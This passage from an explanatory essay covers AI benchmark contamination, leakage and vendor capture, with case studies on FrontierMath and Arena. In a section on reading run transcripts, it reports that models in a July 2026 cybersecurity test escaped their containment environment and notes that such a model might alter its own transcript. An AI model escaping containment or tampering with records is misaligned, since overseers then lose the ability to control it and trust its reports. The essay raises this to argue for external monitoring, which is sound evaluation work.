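Anyone who can put questions to a model can use a simpler method, which is to write new questions that match the old ones in style and difficulty and see whether the model does worse on them. Zhang, Da and colleagues tested models this way on GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems, but many leading models showed little sign of having memorised the old ones.

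The MuSR experiment has since made that second finding harder to interpret. After training on exact copies of half the items, Olmo 3 scored 87.9% on that half and 87.3% on the other. Contamination had raised both scores by more than 20 points, but comparing the halves would have suggested that the model was clean. When Olmo 3 was trained on exact copies of MBPP items, it memorised particular answers, and the gap was 14 points. The method works in cases like that, but it can miss contamination that raises scores on every item of the same kind.

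Small projects also face a statistical problem. Suppose a benchmark has 100 public items and 100 private ones, and a clean model gets about half of each right. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is

√(0.5 × 0.5/100 + 0.5 × 0.5/100) ≈ 7.1 percentage points

A gap has to be 1.96 times as large as this, or about 14 points, to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The leak in the earlier example raised the public score from 50% to 59%. With 100 items in each set, a 9-point gap would be significant only about one time in four.

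The next table shows how the smallest noticeable gap shrinks with more items. Its last column gives the share of public items that would have to leak to produce that gap, assuming the model gets 95% of leaked items right and 50% of the others.

| Items in each set | Gap that stands out | Leaked share needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 points | 31% |
| 500 | 6 points | 14% |
| 1,000 | 4.4 points | 10% |
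| 2,500 | 2.8 points | 6% |

Even these figures are optimistic, because if the true gap is exactly the size shown, the measured gap will fall below the line about half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the nine-point leak, the organisers would need around 480 items in each set.

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, work out a similar limit for detectors in general. Let *L* again be the leaked share, and let *e* be how far apart the detector's average scores for leaked and clean items are, measured in standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting the leak, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, an auditor needs roughly

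number of items ≈ (2.49 / (*L* × *e*))²

With *e* at 0.5, detecting a 20% leak takes about 620 items and detecting a 10% leak takes about 2,480, because halving the leak quadruples the number of items needed. The formula assumes plenty of clean items for comparison and is only a rough guide. Shihab and colleagues found that its recommendations missed the target in all nine setups they tested, so they advise simulating the planned test first.

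A project that finds no contamination should also report how large a leak it could have detected. With 100 items in each set, a quarter of the public items could have leaked without producing a significant gap, so finding no significant gap is weak evidence that nothing leaked.

A clear gap may only mean that the public items are easier. An old model can also serve as an anchor here, if its training ended before anyone published the items. If it shows the same gap, the items differ in difficulty, but if only the newer models show it, a leak is more likely. The old model has to be able to answer a fair share of the items, since one that fails nearly everything will show no gap on any test.

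### Before and after the cutoff

Some benchmarks, such as LiveCodeBench for programming, record each problem's release date. Evaluators can then compare a model's scores on problems released before and after its training cutoff, without writing new ones. A drop after the cutoff suggests that the model had seen some of the earlier problems.

The comparison needs only access to the model and knowledge of its training cutoff date. For a closed model, evaluators have to rely on the date the vendor gives, and later rounds of training can make that date less precise.

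How the questions are written also matters, as Zhang and colleagues showed. They tested eight models on 1,643 multi-step problems drawn from 26 months of mathematics and physics papers. Scores didn't drop on problems from after the cutoff, and on average they rose by about two points. But when models had to fill in missing words from the abstracts, most did worse on papers from after the cutoff. In one group of three models, scores fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points.

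GPT-4 and GPT-4o did clearly worse on the later problems in LiveCodeBench, but the drop disappeared when a language model reworded the problems without changing the solutions. A likely explanation is that the models had memorised the original wording, which no longer helped them once the problems were reworded. If so, the original drop was a sign of contamination, and organisers who use a language model to write or polish their items could lose that sign.

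A drop can also occur without contamination if the problems became harder over time. Organisers can check for this as they do with fresh items, by looking for the same drop in an older model. If a model whose training ended two years earlier shows a drop in the same month, the problems probably became harder.

### Reading the record of the run

None of the methods described so far can detect answers that a model finds during the test. To detect those, somebody has to read the transcript, the record of what the model searched for, opened and ran.

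*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of leakage in models that search the web. In the mildest, the search results include links that contain the benchmark's name or question numbers. In the second, the model finds the article that the question came from, which narrows down the answer. In the most serious, it retrieves a page with both the question and the answer. A program can search the transcripts for benchmark names and the text of the questions, so people only have to read the transcripts it flags.

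For coding tests, reviewers need to check files as well as web pages. They can look for commands that open later versions of the project, which may contain the official solution. Angulo and colleagues cite a study in which scores fell once the testers blocked access to those versions.

The organisers must then decide how to score the affected items. Suppose a model answers 300 of 500 items correctly but found 15 of those answers online. Its score is 60% if all the items count as usual, 58.8% if the 15 are excluded, and 57% if they are marked wrong. The fairest solution is to rerun the 15 without web access or, if that costs too much, to follow a rule chosen in advance.

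This is the only detection method that suits closed models fairly well, because whoever runs the harness already has most of the record and doesn't need to know anything about the model's training. The record can still have gaps. When a vendor's servers run the searches, the tester may see only the links and not the pages, and many vendors hide part of the model's reasoning.

The record also can't be fully trusted if the model has escaped the environment that produces it. In July 2026, models taking a cybersecurity test escaped the environment meant to contain them. A model that can do this may also be able to alter its own transcript, so Angulo and colleagues recommend monitoring from outside the environment, for example with a separate log of network traffic.

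An organiser can't rule out acquisition for everyone who uses the benchmark. The same items can be safe in a laboratory that cuts off the network and contaminated in one that leaves it on. Whoever publishes the score therefore has to say what the model could reach and whether anyone read the transcripts. Angulo and colleagues provide a form for this, with a separate entry for each type of contamination, and they accept "unknown" as an answer. That will often be the only honest answer about a closed model's training data, but an "unknown" about the run itself usually means that nobody checked.

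## Keeping test items out of training data

Outsiders can rarely find out what a closed model was trained on, so organisers try to keep their items out of the training data. Anyone can copy public items, so organisers need developers' help to exclude them. Private items could still reach training data through anyone who sees them, including the vendors whose models they test.

### Marking public files

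A canary string is a long, unique run of characters that organisers put in every file of a benchmark. Developers can then delete any document in their training data that contains it. *Reasons to care about canary strings*, a post on LessWrong, traces the practice to BIG-bench, a benchmark from 2022. Many later benchmarks reuse BIG-bench's string, so a developer who filters for it removes those benchmarks' files too.

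Adding a canary string takes a few minutes, and it can protect a benchmark that no developer has heard of. But the string only protects text that contains it, and people who quote a question in a forum post or translate it rarely copy the string too. A developer who wanted to cheat could also search for the string to find the test files.

Anthropic described its own filters in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5. It deletes a document in any of three cases:

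- The document contains at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark.
- More than 40% of its 20-token runs overlap with those of a benchmark.
- It contains one of two well-known canary strings.

A web page that quotes four questions with their answers passes the first filter, and probably the second too if the quotations are a small part of a long page.

Anthropic also reported that it had failed to remove reworded questions from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, from the training data, along with official solutions and answers written by models. On one question, Claude calculated a probability of 27,903/32,768 and then had to add the numerator and denominator, which gives 60,671. It instead wrote 237, which is correct but doesn't follow from its working, so it had probably memorised the answer. Anthropic now asks organisers to put canary strings in their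 benchmarks, and researchers to put them in any model responses they publish.

Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro can nevertheless reproduce BIG-bench's canary string. An earlier post, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, took Gemini's result as a sign that Google had probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data. The evidence is weaker than that, because a model could also learn the string from articles about canary strings. But a strict filter would have removed those articles too, so if a model knows the string, its developer either doesn't filter for it or misses some copies.

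According to *Reasons to care about canary strings*, Dave Orr has confirmed that Google filters for the text of benchmark questions instead of canary strings. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini defends this as the stronger filter because it can catch a question copied without the string. That argument is reasonable for famous benchmarks, but Google can't search for the text of a benchmark it doesn't have. A small volunteer project therefore gets more protection from a developer that uses both filters, which the commenter would also prefer.

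Neither filter helps much when the items come from material that developers want to train on. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real bugs in open-source software, and the original fixes are public. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every leading model tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem description, for some tasks.

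Anthropic had similar trouble with CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. For Claude Mythos Preview, it removed training images that matched the benchmark's, but most of the question-and-answer pairs remained in the training data as text. It then altered 100 of the questions so that the answers changed. Claude and two rival models scored higher on the altered questions than on the originals, so the leak probably did little to raise the scores, unless the new questions were easier.

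These admissions are good evidence that at least one developer tries to honour canary strings, and that trying isn't enough to keep test items out of training data. Volunteers who publish their items should expect some of them to be used in training.

### Passwords and licences

Organisers can also publish the items in an encrypted file with the password next to it. A crawler collecting web pages for training then saves only scrambled data, while a researcher can open the file in seconds. This protection ends as soon as one user uploads the decrypted items elsewhere. It also does little during the test, because a model that can browse the web and run code may be able to find the password and open the file.

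A sign-in requirement works in much the same way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the company's crawler doesn't access pages that need a password, a sign-in or a CAPTCHA, and that it follows website owners' instructions for crawlers. But Anthropic also trains on datasets that other people compiled, and one of those people might have signed in and copied the page.

A licence can forbid training on the items. It is free to add, and a company's lawyers may take it seriously. But people who copy questions seldom copy the licence, and none of the three filters Anthropic described checks for licences. To enforce one, volunteers would have to prove that a vendor had trained on their items, which is hard from outside the company, and then pay for a lawsuit. In some countries the law may permit the training regardless of the licence.

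### What a vendor sees during a test

Volunteers with enough computers can run an open-weight model themselves, which keeps the questions on their own machines. A closed model runs on its vendor's servers. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that every request has to include the full question, which the vendor could store and later use for training.

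Withholding the answer key from the vendor gives some protection, but a determined vendor that sees the questions could get the answers by hiring experts or by having its best model try each question many times. If an expert's answer costs $200, the answers to 500 questions cost $100,000, less than some companies reportedly spend to top one benchmark. Even without the answers, the vendor can tell from the questions which topics to train on. Unsolved problems are safer, since a vendor that sees one of the open conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős still has to prove it.

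*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, a position paper from Kaggle, recommends treating an evaluation as leaked as soon as anyone puts it online or sends it to a model over the internet. This rule is sensible for deciding when to replace questions but too strict for judging scores, because the first model evaluated on a new test can't have trained on it, and a leak to one vendor doesn't usually help another.

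The usual remedy is an agreement that the vendor won't store the prompts or train on them. Many vendors offer settings for this, so it can cost volunteers nothing, although a small project usually has to accept the standard terms. Epoch AI had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on FrontierMath. The Kaggle paper notes that organisers must trust the vendor not to change its policy and every researcher who handles the questions to follow the rules without a mistake. One contributor who pastes a question into a personal chatbot account can expose it despite the agreement. Humanity's Last Exam filtered its submissions with several models, so vendors' servers had probably received even the questions that later became its private set.

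Outsiders have almost no way to check whether vendors keep these agreements. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write that contracts and "zero-logging protocols" have long kept outside testers' prompts confidential, but they are describing their own employer, Google. Informal tests also depend on vendors' word. The programmer Simon Willison asks each new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, and readers often wonder whether vendors now train for it. The evidence Willison quotes against this is an OpenAI employee's denial.

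The pilot that Isaac and colleagues describe replaces some of this trust with technology. It used an enclave, a protected computing environment that keeps its contents hidden even from the machine's operator. The testers' prompts and Google's model went into the enclave, which ran only code that both sides had approved. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that Google couldn't see the prompts or the responses, and the testers couldn't see the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, ran unreleased prompts from the benchmark consortium MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its own.

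Volunteers can't use this method unless a vendor agrees to it. The pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and fairly old model, in an enclave on Google's own cloud, so the testers still relied on Google's technology. It also took a lot of work by Google's security, legal and engineering staff. The pilot was still a clear advance on a 2024 trial in which Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute used only public material. The United States government has since signed a research agreement with OpenMined, announced in NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*. For most evaluations in 2026, though, a vendor's promise is still the only protection.

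### When hundreds of people know the questions

Volunteer projects have a problem that a small company team mostly avoids, which is that many people know the items. Suppose a benchmark has 200 contributors, and each has a 0.5% chance of leaking what they know in a given year, whether by selling it or by leaving a file in a public folder. The chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Over three years it rises to 95%. How much this matters depends on what each person can read. The table assumes 1,000 items, five written by each contributor.

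| Who can read what | Average number of items lost in a year |
|---|---|
| All 200 contributors read everything | 633 |
| Contributors read only their own five items | 5 |
| Contributors also review ten items by other people | about 15 |
| Contributors read only their own, and five organisers read everything | about 30 |

In the last row, the five organisers account for about 25 of the 30 lost items, although there are 40 times as many contributors. So once a project has divided up access among its contributors, it gains more by letting fewer people open the full file than by vetting contributors more carefully.

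Dividing up access also makes mistakes harder to find. Open access to the full set of questions helped the 49 Leipzig mathematicians catch errors, but at the same rate of leaks, it would give the set a 22% chance of leaking each year. Assigning two reviewers to each question keeps most of the checking at a much lower risk, provided the reviewers know the subject.

The 0.5% figure is an assumption, and leaks aren't independent if everyone uses the same badly protected website. A leak does no harm until the items reach a developer's training data, and a question mentioned to a friend may never get there. But organisers seldom learn about a leak, so they should plan to replace items even if nothing seems to have gone wrong.

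### Replacing the questions

New questions help because a model can't have memorised something written after its training ended. Truong and colleagues cite a case in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older programming problems from the site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. The newer problems may have been harder, but probably not by enough to explain the difference.

LiveBench made regular replacement of its questions its main feature. VentureBeat's *LiveBench is an open LLM benchmark using contamination-free test data* (2024) describes its launch in June 2024 by a team from Abacus.AI, Nvidia and three universities. One of its creators, Micah Goldblum, said "funding and support" from Abacus.AI had turned a small idea into a large project. The benchmark began with 960 questions in 18 tasks, covering mathematics, coding, reasoning, language, following instructions and data analysis.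 Every question had a definite answer that a program could check, and the team planned to release new questions every month.

LiveBench's questions came from recent mathematics competitions, scientific papers, news articles and film synopses. This makes new items fairly easy to produce, but it leaves the benchmark open to derivative contamination, where a model has trained on the material behind a question. LiveBench also keeps its newest questions private for a while, according to the Kaggle paper, which protects the questions but not their sources.

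Test questions taken from recent sources can soon end up in training data. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026, and its training data ran until May. LiveBench took its mathematics questions from competitions held in the previous 12 months. By July, most of a year's competitions would have predated the model's cutoff, so their solutions could have been in its training data. The model's system card also lists a test from after the cutoff, the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, which took place in July.

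Frequent replacement takes a lot of work. If the organisers of a 600-question benchmark replace 100 questions a month, no question is more than six months old, but they need 1,200 new ones a year. At two hours each for writing and checking, that is 2,400 hours, more than one full-time job. The organisers also have to rerun their anchor models after each replacement. When volunteers lose interest or a sponsor stops paying, replacement stops and the questions get older.

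A competition with a deadline needs fresh questions only once, because all the teams enter their models before anyone reveals the test and so can't learn from each other's attempts. The Kaggle paper describes several ways to do this. In one contest, 1,625 teams predicted protein functions that no laboratory had yet established, and the organisers scored the predictions months later against newly published results. For the Konwinski Prize, the organisers freeze the teams' models for three months and then test them on software problems reported during that time.

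Nobody can leak answers that don't exist yet, but this protection works only for questions that will soon have answers, and the models may be out of date by the time the results arrive. Kaggle can also keep the test away from vendors by running entries on its own computers with no internet connection. This is practical for open-weight models, but the vendor of a closed model would have to give Kaggle the model, and Kaggle's owner, Google, competes with most of these vendors.

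Test data can leak even in competitions. In an earthquake prediction competition, a few teams found a research paper that described the test data and used it to their advantage.

### PeerBench

PeerBench tries to combine many contributors with private, short-lived questions. *Benchmarking is Broken* proposed it in October 2025 as a kind of supervised exam for AI models, governed by the people who write and review the tests. It works like this:

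1. A contributor writes a private test and a program that scores the answers, and sends the system a hash of both. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one letter of the file gives a different code. Anyone can later check that the contributor didn't alter the test after seeing the results.
2. A central server arranges for every registered model to take the test. Each model takes it only once.
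3. The server picks at least three reviewers at random. They see small, random parts of the test as images, check the scoring, and rate the test from −1 to 2.
4. The system gives the test a weight that depends on the reviews and on the contributor's reputation.
5. The test joins a pool of live tests, and another test leaves the pool. The server removes a test with zero weight if there is one, and otherwise the oldest.
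6. The platform publishes the retired test with its reviews, scores and the models' answers, and never uses it again.

If *q* is the average rating, with more trusted reviewers counting for more, and *r* is the contributor's reputation, the weight is

*w* = max(0, 0.7*q* + 0.3 × min(2, *r*/100))

A model's overall score is the average of its test scores, weighted by *w*. Suppose a contributor with a reputation of 100 submits a test rated 1.5, and a newcomer with no reputation submits one rated 0.5. The tests' weights are 1.35 and 0.35. A model that scores 80% on the first test and 40% on the second gets about 72% overall, compared with an unweighted average of 60%.

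The formula, which the paper presents as open to change, favors established contributors too much. If someone with a reputation of 200 submits a test that reviewers rate at −0.5, the test still gets a weight of 0.25, which is more than a newcomer gets for a test rated 0.3. Reputation is a running total of past ratings plus bonuses for proven expertise, so people can build it up by submitting many decent tests.

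Another weakness is that reviewers earn reputation by agreeing with the final ratings. A specialist who spots a subtle mistake that two generalists overlook therefore loses reputation. Reviewers who care about their standing might learn to guess what the others will think.

The random checks in step 3 should deter contributors from faking results. If someone has falsified 10% of the items in a test and reviewers see ten items chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one falsified item is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With twenty items it is 88%. But every item checked is revealed to a reviewer, who could photograph the screen even if the item is sent as an image. The hash also doesn't stop a contributor from privately trying dozens of tests on a favourite model and submitting only the ones it passes.

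Participants with low reputations face removal. The paper also describes an "ideal workflow" in which contributors and reviewers put down a deposit. Those who cheat lose their deposits, and the others share the forfeited money. The platform could add to those rewards by charging vendors for tests.

A prototype of PeerBench is online, and Forest AI's *AI Validation Infrastructure* lists it as live and open source alongside commercial products such as private datasets for insurance and medicine. Forest AI's chief executive and chief technology officer are among the PeerBench paper's authors, so a company with an interest in AI testing is closely involved in a project meant to belong to its community.

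Other parts remain proposals. The paper calls for running models in a sealed environment, but in the prototype the models stay on their makers' servers and receive the questions there, so PeerBench has the same leak as any other test of a closed model. The rule that each model takes a test only once doesn't fix this. If a vendor registers one model in March and another in June, its servers will already have received some of the second model's tests when the first model took them. The paper acknowledges this and treats a new model's score as preliminary until all the tests that predate its arrival have been retired.

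A stricter design would test all registered models at the same moment on the same secret questions, then publish the questions. This would largely solve the problem, but vendors would have to wait for the next test date, and models from different rounds would have taken different tests. The paper proposes offering both kinds of testing eventually, and the prototype prioritises immediate testing. The paper also calls for other researchers to analyse how well the system would resist attempts to exploit it. PeerBench has a working website, but until that analysis is done, it is best seen as a promising plan.

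### Checking questions that nobody can see

The main objection to secret tests is that outsiders can't check them. A private benchmark may have wrong answers, or questions that suit one company's models, and only the organisers would know. FrontierMath, for example, had errors that went unnoticed for a long time.

Truong and colleagues reply that organisers can hide the questions and still publish almost everything else, including what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. For the SAT, the American college entrance exam, the College Board keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. Scale AI keeps both the questions and much of the design of its SEAL leaderboards private, so readers have to trust the company.

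Publishing the design lets outsiders object to a bad method, but it doesn't let them find errors in the answer key. *Benchmarking is Broken* therefore proposes releasing every question after it retires. This should keep errors from staying hidden forever, but someone could choose a model in January because of its score and learn only in July that the score depended on faulty questions. Organisers who publish retired questions should also recalculate the old scores.

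Organisers who can't retire every question can retire a random sample and release it for outside experts to check. If they release 100 of 1,000 questions and the experts find that 12 have wrong answers in the key, then probably between 6% and 18% of the other 900 do too. The sample has to be random, because the oldest questions, or the ones the organisers feel most confident about, may be better or worse than the rest.

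Outside experts can also check live questions if they promise to keep them secret. If each of ten such auditors has the same 0.5% yearly risk of a leak as the contributors, together they would add about a 5% chance per year that material they can all read will leak. That risk is usually worth taking if nobody independent has ever checked the benchmark's answer keys.

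## Funding and ownership as routes to capture

Outside experts can check a benchmark's secret questions only if the organisers are free to share them. In a deal that funded the FrontierMath benchmark, Epoch AI agreed to get OpenAI's written permission before sharing the problems that OpenAI commissioned. One of the companies being tested can therefore decide who inspects most of the test.

### What counts as capture

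An evaluation is captured when its rules, access or reporting come to serve the vendors. The rules determine which items count and how the organisers score them. Access means who can see the items and who can run models on them. Reporting means which results become public and what readers learn about how the organisers got them.

One way to recognise capture is to ask whether the organisers would have made the same decision if no vendor had paid them or owned anything they needed. A decision can suit a vendor and still pass this test. For example, ARC Prize's second harness suited OpenAI, but there was a good case for it anyway.

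Suppose a wind-farm developer pays volunteers to count birds at a site where it wants to build. The developer has a conflict of interest if it can affect the count, even if it never tries. If the volunteers are hard of hearing and miss high-pitched songs, the count has an unintended bias. If someone deletes the eagles from the records, that is fraud. The survey is captured if the contract lets the developer choose the dates and it chooses the weeks before the migrating birds arrive. The survey will then find few birds even if every volunteer is honest and every record is correct.

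Detecting this kind of capture requires finding out who chose the dates, because checking for false records won't reveal it. Capture can also affect only part of an evaluation. For example, a vendor might control who sees the items while independent staff do all the scoring. It is therefore more useful to ask which decisions a payer can influence than whether a project is independent.

### Sponsors and campaigners in citizen science

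In citizen science, the volunteers themselves often have a stake in the result. *Philosophical Foundations for Citizen Science* (Elliott and Rosenberg, 2019) discusses groups in Louisiana who sampled the air near industrial plants with cheap equipment called "buckets". Regulators pointed out that a bucket measures the air for a short time, while the state's standards apply to averages over a day or a year. The residents took short samples because they suspected that brief spikes in pollution were making them ill, and the existing rules didn't deal with spikes.

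The choice of method can greatly change the result. Suppose a plant releases a pollutant for one hour at 240 units, and the air is clean for the rest of the day. A resident who fills a bucket during that hour will measure 240, but the average for the day is 10. If the legal limit for the daily average is 50, the plant has obeyed the law even though its neighbours breathed almost five times that level for an hour.

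Both numbers are correct, but a campaigner who presented 240 as typical would mislead people, and so would a plant owner who presented 10 as proof that the air was always safe. Elliott and Rosenberg conclude that advocacy doesn't disqualify a project, as long as people are open about their methods and assumptions and others can scrutinise them. Everyone in the dispute can then decide whether to accept the findings.

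Having a stake in the results can even improve the research. In Madison, Wisconsin, members of a citizens' group questioned professional risk assessors' assumptions about pollution in the local lakes, how many fish people caught there for food, and which parts of the fish they ate. Professionals may not notice an assumption they all share. This fits Aceves-Bueno and colleagues' finding that volunteers with a stake agreed more closely with professionals.

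These are principles and examples, not measurements. Elliott and Rosenberg take seriously the worry, which they credit to Resnik and colleagues, that volunteers may have ideological conflicts of interest. But they don't estimate how often a sponsor or a campaign has changed a citizen science result, or test whether readers judge a finding differently once they know who paid for it. Their evidence of changed results comes from professional science. They cite studies suggesting that, in some areas, the results of industry-funded research favour the funders. We can reasonably expect the same when industry pays for volunteer monitoring, but we can't tell from this evidence how large the effect would be.

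Disclosure is also not enough by itself. Someone who learns that a plant's owner paid for an air survey has reason to be suspicious, but needs the data and the sampling times to work out how far to adjust the numbers. This is why Elliott and Rosenberg recommend opening data and methods and publishing results systematically, as well as being open about values.

### What OpenAI got from FrontierMath

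In November 2024, Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems by more than 60 mathematicians. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved 25.2% of the problems; no earlier model had solved more than 2%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, OpenAI's connection with the benchmark became public the same day, in a note Epoch AI added to the fifth version of its paper. The note thanked OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark" but gave no details.

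The details followed in January. Epoch AI explained that it had approached several possible funders before reaching an agreement with OpenAI, and that the terms were as follows:

- OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them.
- It can see all the problems and solutions, except that Epoch AI would withhold the solutions to a set of 50. Epoch AI was still finishing that set in January.
- Epoch AI can test any company's models on the problems and publish the results.
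- Epoch AI can't give the problems or answers to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.
- Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal its involvement publicly. It asked before the November launch and got permission shortly before the o3 announcement.

Even if OpenAI keeps its verbal promise not to train on the problems, it can still use them to guide development. A company that can run a benchmark whenever it likes can test many experimental models on it and keep whichever changes raise the score. This gives OpenAI an advantage, because no other vendor could do it with these problems. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did so with o3.

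Fortune (2025) called the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal". Critics made several separate complaints, and the evidence for them varies widely.

### Was the score false?

OpenAI had tested o3 itself, so in January nobody else could confirm the 25.2%. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the figure was accurate but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it before testing the model on the held-out problems.

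Epoch AI got lower scores when it later tested the released models. According to Crouse in *OpenAI’s o3*, o4-mini did best, with between 15% and 19%, and o3 came third. The gap was wider for o3-mini. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that OpenAI had the model solving over 32% of the problems with a Python tool, while Epoch AI got 11%. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a better harness, let the model compute for longer or tested it on different problems, but said it didn't have full insight into OpenAI's methods.

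Those explanations are plausible, because harnesses have produced gaps as large as this on other benchmarks. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Epoch AI found no significant difference between its own results and those vendors reported for the top models it tested, which also counts against the idea that vendors invent their scores. For GPT-5, OpenAI had reported 85.7% and Epoch AI measured 84.5%.

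The best way to check whether access to FrontierMath problems gave OpenAI's models an unfair advantage is to compare their scores on the problems OpenAI can study with their scores on those it can't. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* makes this comparison for a later model, GPT-5.4 Pro.

| Part of FrontierMath | OpenAI has the solutions | Epoch AI holds out the solutions |
|---|---|---|
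| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |

If OpenAI had trained on the solutions, the model should have done better on the problems in the middle column. It did better on them in Tiers 1–3 but much worse in Tier 4, and neither difference is statistically significant. The check is weak because there are so few held-out problems. If access really added ten points on Tiers 1–3, a test of this size would find a significant difference only about one time in four. The result also concerns a model released long after o3.

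The economist Paul Romer raised a more basic objection to the held-out set in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*. He wanted to see how o3 did on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen, and complained that OpenAI would own even the held-out problem statements. He was right that this weakens the check, because at $1,000 a solution OpenAI could have bought answers to all 50 for $50,000. Nothing suggests that it did, but the held-out set was supposed to spare readers from having to trust OpenAI on this.

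OpenAI also paid for Tier 4, but the arrangement is better. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* states that Epoch AI holds out both the problems and solutions for 20 of the 48 private items, although OpenAI's servers still receive the problems during a test.

There is good evidence that OpenAI's score wasn't comparable with the scores Epoch AI published afterwards, but none that it was false. Readers in December 2024 had no way of knowing that the scores wouldn't be comparable.

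### Were the mathematicians wronged?

The mathematicians who contributed problems had signed agreements to keep them confidential. Most of the mathematicians believed that only Epoch AI would use the problems, according to a forum post that The Decoder cites. Epoch AI confirms that many contributors didn't know about the sponsorship.

In Epoch AI's defence, it paid the writers, and everybody knew that the benchmark would test commercial models, including OpenAI's. But writing problems to test every company's models is different from supplying one company with a private copy. Some mathematicians might have refused to do that, or asked for more money, but they found out too late to withdraw their problems.

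Epoch AI's contract barred it from announcing OpenAI's name, but it could have told every contributor that an AI company was paying for the work, and it told only some of them. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admitted the mistake and said they should have pushed harder for permission to be open, particularly with the mathematicians. Epoch AI promised to contact contributors individually, and to tell future contributors about industry funding and access to data before they take part.

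The contributors would have had the same complaint even if o3's score had been exactly right. The complaint would be stronger in a volunteer project, where contributors work unpaid because of what they think the work is for.

### Could outsiders tell?

Until 20 December 2024, readers couldn't learn that OpenAI had supported FrontierMath. For about a month after that, careful readers could learn of the support, but not that OpenAI owned the problems or had most of the solutions. Anyone who compared o3's 25.2% with the 2% of earlier models during those weeks lacked the information they most needed to judge o3's score.

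Epoch AI now discloses much more about OpenAI's involvement. Its results page, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, says that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, and links to a conflict-of-interest statement. The post about GPT-5.4 Pro gives the exact number of problems and solutions that OpenAI has. Readers of that post can compare scores on the problems OpenAI has with scores on the rest, which they couldn't do if it disclosed only OpenAI's sponsorship.

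The disclosure has also spread beyond Epoch AI's website. Our World in Data, which republishes FrontierMath scores, tells its readers that OpenAI funded the benchmark and that OpenAI's own GPT models are among those tested. By contrast, other people soon dropped the harness labels when they quoted ARC-AGI-3's scores. Epoch AI's note is probably easier to keep because it is short and applies to every score on the page.

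### How Arena became a company

Arena, by contrast, announces its funding. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the voting site in 2023. SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation platform LMArena is becoming a real startup* (2025) reported that in April 2025 its founders said they were forming a company, Arena Intelligence Inc. They hadn't worked out how it would make money, but they expected AI companies to want its services.

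In September 2025 Arena began selling AI Evaluations, a service that analyses how the site's visitors respond to a customer's models. Annualised revenue, meaning a year's revenue at the current rate, had reached $30 million by December. By June 2026 it was $100 million, according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*.

Investors put $100 million into Arena in May 2025 and another $150 million in January 2026. The University of California's investment office was one of two lead investors in the second round, which valued the company at $1.7 billion. In October 2026 Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion. Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures led that round, and Salesforce's venture arm also invested (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026).

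### Arena's case for its neutrality

Arena's founders say they needed a company to keep the site going. A few students built the original project, and users complained that it was slow and buggy. The company, then called LMArena, promised that its leaderboard would never favour or disfavour any provider, and said that staying neutral would always be essential to its success.

That last point is a serious argument. Vendors value a high ranking because other people trust the leaderboard, and they would stop paying for evaluations that nobody trusted. Arena's customers also compete with each other. If Arena secretly helped one, the others would have a motive to expose it and the technical staff to look for evidence.

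The voting method also gives some protection. Visitors compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them, so a customer can't pay Arena to make people prefer its brand. To favor a customer, Arena would have to manipulate how it chooses models, handles votes or calculates the ranking, and several employees would probably know.

LMArena made more specific commitments when it started selling evaluations. It said it would evaluate all models by the same method, whether or not their makers were customers, and that a "sizable portion" of the comparisons would always go to open-source and publicly available models. It also promised to keep key datasets and research public, keep the leaderboard free to read, and offer flexible prices to open-weight developers and nonprofits.

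Arena's founders could also fairly ask who else would pay for the site. Few volunteers could afford to run a site with millions of users, and a grant would make it dependent on the funder.

### The case against

The simplest objection is that Arena earns its money from companies it ranks. Sacra, which publishes estimates about private companies, thinks Arena's early revenue came mostly from a few large AI labs and other big businesses. Customers pay according to how much they use the service, so an unhappy one can cut its spending before a contract ends. If a single vendor supplied a fifth of the revenue, or $20 million a year, it could put that money at risk without mentioning its ranking.

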